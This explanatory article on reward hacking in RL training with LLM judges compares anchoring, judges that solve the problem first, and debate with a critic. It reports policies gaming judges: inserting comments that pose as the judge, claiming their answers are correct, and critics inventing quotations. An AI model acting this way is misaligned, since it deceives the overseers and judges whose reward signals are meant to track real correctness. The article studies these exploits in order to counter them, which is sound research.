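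Other exploits don't fit the assumption well. One of the judges that Lyu and colleagues tested accepted a lone "{" on 85 percent of problems but almost none of the other worthless answers, and plausibility doesn't easily explain this. In one of Haosen Wang's tests, a Llama judge accepted ordinary wrong answers more often than wrong answers learned against a small Qwen judge. If training had only made the answers more plausible by standards both judges shared, Llama should have accepted them at least as often as ordinary ones. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less about a policy's outputs as training went on, especially if they had different pretraining. Rotation or an ensemble may well work against exploits like these, because a second judge would often have rejected them.

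## Whether a different way of judging does better than a changing judge

When Qwen3-4B, one of the three judges on Zhou's panel, had to solve each problem itself before giving a verdict, it rejected most of the wrong answers the panel had accepted. Its weights had not changed. If this works on other tasks too, developers may have less need to retrain, rotate or hide a judge.

### Answering before judging

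Zhou tried several procedures with Qwen3-4B on the arithmetic answers that the policy wrote after training on its own verdicts.

| What the judge had to do | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|
| Score the policy's answer | 89 |
| Recompute the answer, and reject the policy's if unsure | 71.9 |
| Write down its own answer, then compare | 1.2 |
| Solve the problem without seeing the policy's answer | 1.0 |

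(The first three rows come from a sample of 128 problems, so 1.2 percent is only about one accepted answer. The last row comes from the full set of 1,319.)

The second and third procedures both tell the judge to work out the answer for itself, but in the third the judge must write "My answer:" and a result before making any comparison, and the policy's answer passes only if the two match. The judge's own answer was right 97 percent of the time, even with the policy's wrong solution in view. Zhou concludes that the judge could solve these problems all along, but that seeing a finished solution anchors its verdict, pulling it towards agreement. A Llama judge with 8 billion parameters also improved, accepting only 3.5 percent of the wrong answers when it had to write its own answer first.

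*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) was an early report of the anchoring problem. It found that a judge told to reason step by step often repeated exactly the mistake in the answer it was grading. Its remedy was to have the judge solve the problem separately, then grade with its own solution as a reference.

### How the judge's own ability limits its mistakes

A wrong answer passes only if the judge makes the same mistake, so the false-positive rate cannot exceed the judge's own error rate on the problems the policy got wrong. Suppose a policy gets 20 problems right and 80 wrong, and the judge is equally accurate on both groups.

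| Judge's accuracy (%) | Highest possible false-positive rate (%) | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted, at most | Wrong answers accepted if one in five of the judge's mistakes matches the policy's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 60 | 8 | 48 | 9.6 |

The last column is more realistic than the one before it, because two models that both get a problem wrong often give different wrong answers. Even so, the weaker judge would approve slightly more wrong answers than right ones, and would reject 12 of the 20 right answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that rejecting right answers damages training less than approving wrong ones, when judges are equally good overall at telling right from wrong.

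A judge's overall accuracy can make the limit look lower than it is, since problems that are hard for the policy are often hard for the judge too. If the judge fails on 10 problems in 100 and the policy fails on 20, including 8 of those 10, the judge is 90 percent accurate overall but only 60 percent accurate on the problems the policy gets wrong. It could then accept up to 40 percent of the wrong answers.

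Reference answers work worst when they come from the policy itself. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies training in which the policy's most common answer to a problem counts as correct. In a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on difficult competition problems, almost all the majority answers were wrong. Over the course of training, nearly all the policy's attempts at a problem came to agree, and its accuracy fell to zero.

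A judge that exceeds this limit is not working independently, and the excess indicates how much it depends on the policy's answer. For Qwen3-4B the limit was 7 percent, but when told to recompute it accepted 71.9 percent, an excess of 0.649. Zhou proves that if the judge solves and compares as instructed, its own answer must carry at least 2 × 0.649² = 0.84 nats, or 1.2 bits, of information about the answer it was shown.

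### Training on the judge's own answers

Zhou then repeated the training with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. In three runs of two rounds each, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so its true false-positive rate is unlikely to be above 1 percent. In the earlier runs, where the judge scored the answers directly, that rate had risen from 65 to 89 percent.

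The result held when Gemma-3-12B was the policy and Qwen3-4B judged its answers by solving the problems first. Qwen3-4B accepted about 0.5 percent of the wrong answers in all three runs. When Gemma judged its own answers, it learned to exploit its verdicts with two of the same three random seeds. Qwen3-4B accepted 62 and 64 percent of the wrong answers from those two runs when it scored them directly, but no more than 1 percent when it solved the problems first. Extra reasoning may explain part of that difference, because Zhou allowed the judge 2,048 tokens to solve a problem and only 256 to score an answer.

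However, the policies did not become more accurate. Gemma's accuracy started at 24 percent and finished between 21 and 26 percent. Two short rounds may be too little training to raise accuracy much, since rewarding the true answers had improved Zhou's Qwen policy by only about 3 points.

The judge also had a large advantage over the policy because Zhou had suppressed the policy's reasoning. The same model solved about 20 percent of the problems as the policy and 93 percent as the judge. Nobody has trained a policy this way until it became more capable than the judge. In Zhou's best-of-n test on code, the smallest judge was slightly easier to exploit when it committed to its own solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong.

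No experiment compares this procedure directly with retraining. Wolf and colleagues' retrained judges were still open to over-optimisation after four rounds, but they scored responses to general instructions, which have no single answer to match.

### Two copies of the policy argue before a frozen judge

A judge that cannot solve a problem may still recognise a mistake when someone points it out. This is the idea behind debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed as a training method in 2018. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested it at Google DeepMind. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which includes any training on an AI judge's scores.)

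Their policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and their frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools. The judge could solve about two thirds of them. The policy began slightly below that level but soon overtook it. Each debate had four steps:

1. One copy of the policy, the solver, writes a solution.
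2. A second copy, the critic, reads the solution and writes a critique, with a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six votes accept the answer, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

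The two copies share their weights, and training improves them in both roles at once. Each can reason privately before it writes. For comparison, the researchers also trained the solver with the judge but no critic, and separately on the true answers. In the debate and judge-only runs, they used the true answers only to measure the results.

They measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the truth:

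MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers that the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right. If the judge accepts 54 of these and 10 of the wrong ones, its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.66. If it later accepts 58 right answers and 34 wrong ones, the policy's average reward rises from 0.64 to 0.92, but the MCC falls to 0.21. The MCC also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject too many right answers, so a drop can reveal exploits by either the policy or the critic.

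### What debate training achieved

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 |
| Debate | 74.7 |
| True answers | 77.3 |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points) between training on the judge alone and training on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, the judge's MCC fell steadily and the solver's accuracy declined while the reward kept rising. With debate, the MCC held steady for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because developers without true answers cannot tell when to stop training.

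The difference in peak accuracy is based on four debate runs and three runs with the judge alone. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9 percent, but acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats several answers to one question as independent evidence. The experiment does extend the evidence beyond Qwen models, which were used in 44 of the 46 training studies that *Checking the Checkers* reviewed.

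Without a critic, the solver learned to add comments in which it posed as the judge or a critic. About 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30 percent complete, and nearly all did by 60 percent. Meanwhile, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checks became more superficial. Solvers trained with a critic did not add these comments late in training, though they still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

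The judge stayed frozen in these runs, but the critic kept learning. In preliminary experiments with frozen critics, debate matched the judge alone or did worse. The result therefore suggests that developers can keep the judge frozen if something else adapts to the new ways the policy exploits it, but it does not show that a fixed way of judging is enough. The critic learns from the judge's votes, so training it needs no outside labels, unlike retraining the judge.

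Other changes to the procedure failed. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the policy learned to exploit it even faster. Asking the solver for short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, lowered peak accuracy and led to worse hacking later.

Debate also helped a weaker judge, which the researchers created by turning off the judge's private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Adding a critic kept this judge's verdicts accurate for longer, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped further. With that extra turn, the solver became nearly as accurate as in ordinary debates with the stronger judge. The extra turn did not help the stronger judge.

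### Whether debate rewards persuasion

Both sides in a debate are rewarded for convincing the judge, and this reward can favour rhetoric over truth. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critics wrote long critiques and won almost every debate, and the solvers' accuracy collapsed. Critics with a word limit still used bold type and capital letters, and against the weakened judge they invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues also rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic learned to do this only slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions.

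Rhetoric can sway people too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one AI debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side tried to gain an advantage through jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early framing of the case. These tactics moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether it was right or wrong. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge.

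Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reply that developers keep only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and accept that the critic may lie. One test with the weakened judge supports them. The researchers told the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the judge. The judge's verdicts were worse than in normal debates, but training still brought the solver to about the same peak accuracy. However, instructions are easier to override than dishonesty that a model has learned. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also concede that the word limits may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

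Experiments without training suggest that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. In the three pairs that met these conditions, the critic improved the judge's verdicts and lowered its false-positive rate by 7 to 10 points. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to treat its criticism as testimony rather than check it.

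The benefit may also depend on the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used debates about little-known scientific and technical developments. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41 to 58 percent. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. The study did not use the verdicts to train a model, so its results show only how well judges use a debate, not what a policy would learn from it.

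### The cost of more careful judging

Debate needs a critique for every solution, and only about half of each training batch improves the solver. Kenton and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, so debate took longer to reach its peak. They argue that the extra computation is justified because accuracy then holds up without careful early stopping. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique provided almost all of the benefit in their tests, which would save the computation needed for further turns.

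Making the judge solve the problem can also take a lot of compute. In the code experiment, Zhou allowed the judge up to 24,576 tokens for its own solution. But a judge that isn't given the policy's answer has to solve each problem only once, and developers can compare its solution with every answer in a GRPO group.

### Essays, advice and images

Having the judge commit to its own answer first works in arithmetic because a program can check whether two numbers match. A judge can also write its own essay first, but it then has to decide whether a different essay is equally good, and the policy can influence that decision. The pairwise judge in Liu and Yu's experiments wrote its own answer to the harder questions, but requirements the policy invented still misled it.

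Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, measured how much a reference helps on such tasks. They had eleven language models choose the better of two responses and compared the models' choices with people's.

| What the judge received | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|
| A basic prompt | 72.3 |
| A more detailed prompt | 73.7 |
| A basic prompt and its own response, written first | 73.3 |
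| A basic prompt and a response by GPT-4o | 74.0 |
| Detailed instructions for using a response by GPT-4o | 79.1 |

Writing a response first gained only one point. A stronger model's response helped much more, but only when the prompt explained how to use it.

Shi and colleagues then trained two models on the models' own verdicts, which were made using DeepSeek-V3's responses as references. These models scored 2 to 6 points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on verdicts made without references, though references helped one of them less on creative tasks. The higher scores do not rule out exploits, because both benchmarks use AI judges and the policies with invented rules also did well on one of them, Arena-Hard. References also do not always prevent simple tricks, since the judge that accepted "Solution" had a reference.

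For open-ended tasks, Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a rubric before reading the answer. But a rubric written in advance can reward the wrong thing. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests rubrics written by language models on questions that the available evidence cannot settle. In one case, an answer that confidently gave a probability of 0.0 percent scored 64 points more than an honest one. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policies also scored higher on fixed rubrics while their answers became less accurate and less relevant.

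*OPD Before RL* (2026) found that policies trained on rubrics learned to claim that their answers were correct, and that the judge often rewarded these claims. When the judge regraded 3,082 suspicious answers and had to ignore such claims and quote the text that met each criterion, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.40. Because the policies had already written these answers, the result does not show whether a policy could learn to exploit the stricter procedure too.

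A critic that learns alongside the policy might do better, as in the debates about mathematics. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains a critic and a writer together on creative writing and research reports. However, all the judge-based rewards come from gpt-oss-120b, the model that accepted the invented usage policies. Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to test debate on open-ended tasks, using a stronger hidden judge in place of true answers. This check could fail in the same way.

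For images, *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) replaces a single preference score with explicit rules. In its example, the preference model HPSv3 gave a high score to an attractive image that got details of the prompt wrong, and the separate rules revealed those errors. But rules catch only the faults they cover, and a judge can detect repeated layouts like the cartoon signboard only by comparing images across prompts.

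*PromptEcho* (2026) does not ask for a verdict at all. It shows the image to a frozen vision-language model and measures how easily the model could reproduce the prompt:

reward = average log-probability of the prompt's tokens, given the image

If the prompt is "three green apples", with one token per word, and the image shows only two, the probability of "three" might fall from 0.8 to 0.1. If the other words are unaffected, the reward falls by ln(8)/3, or about 0.69. The method uses the model for its original training task, predicting text from images, and needs no human ratings. But a generator might also raise the reward by writing the prompt on the image, much as the caption above the eight turtles misled LLaVA.
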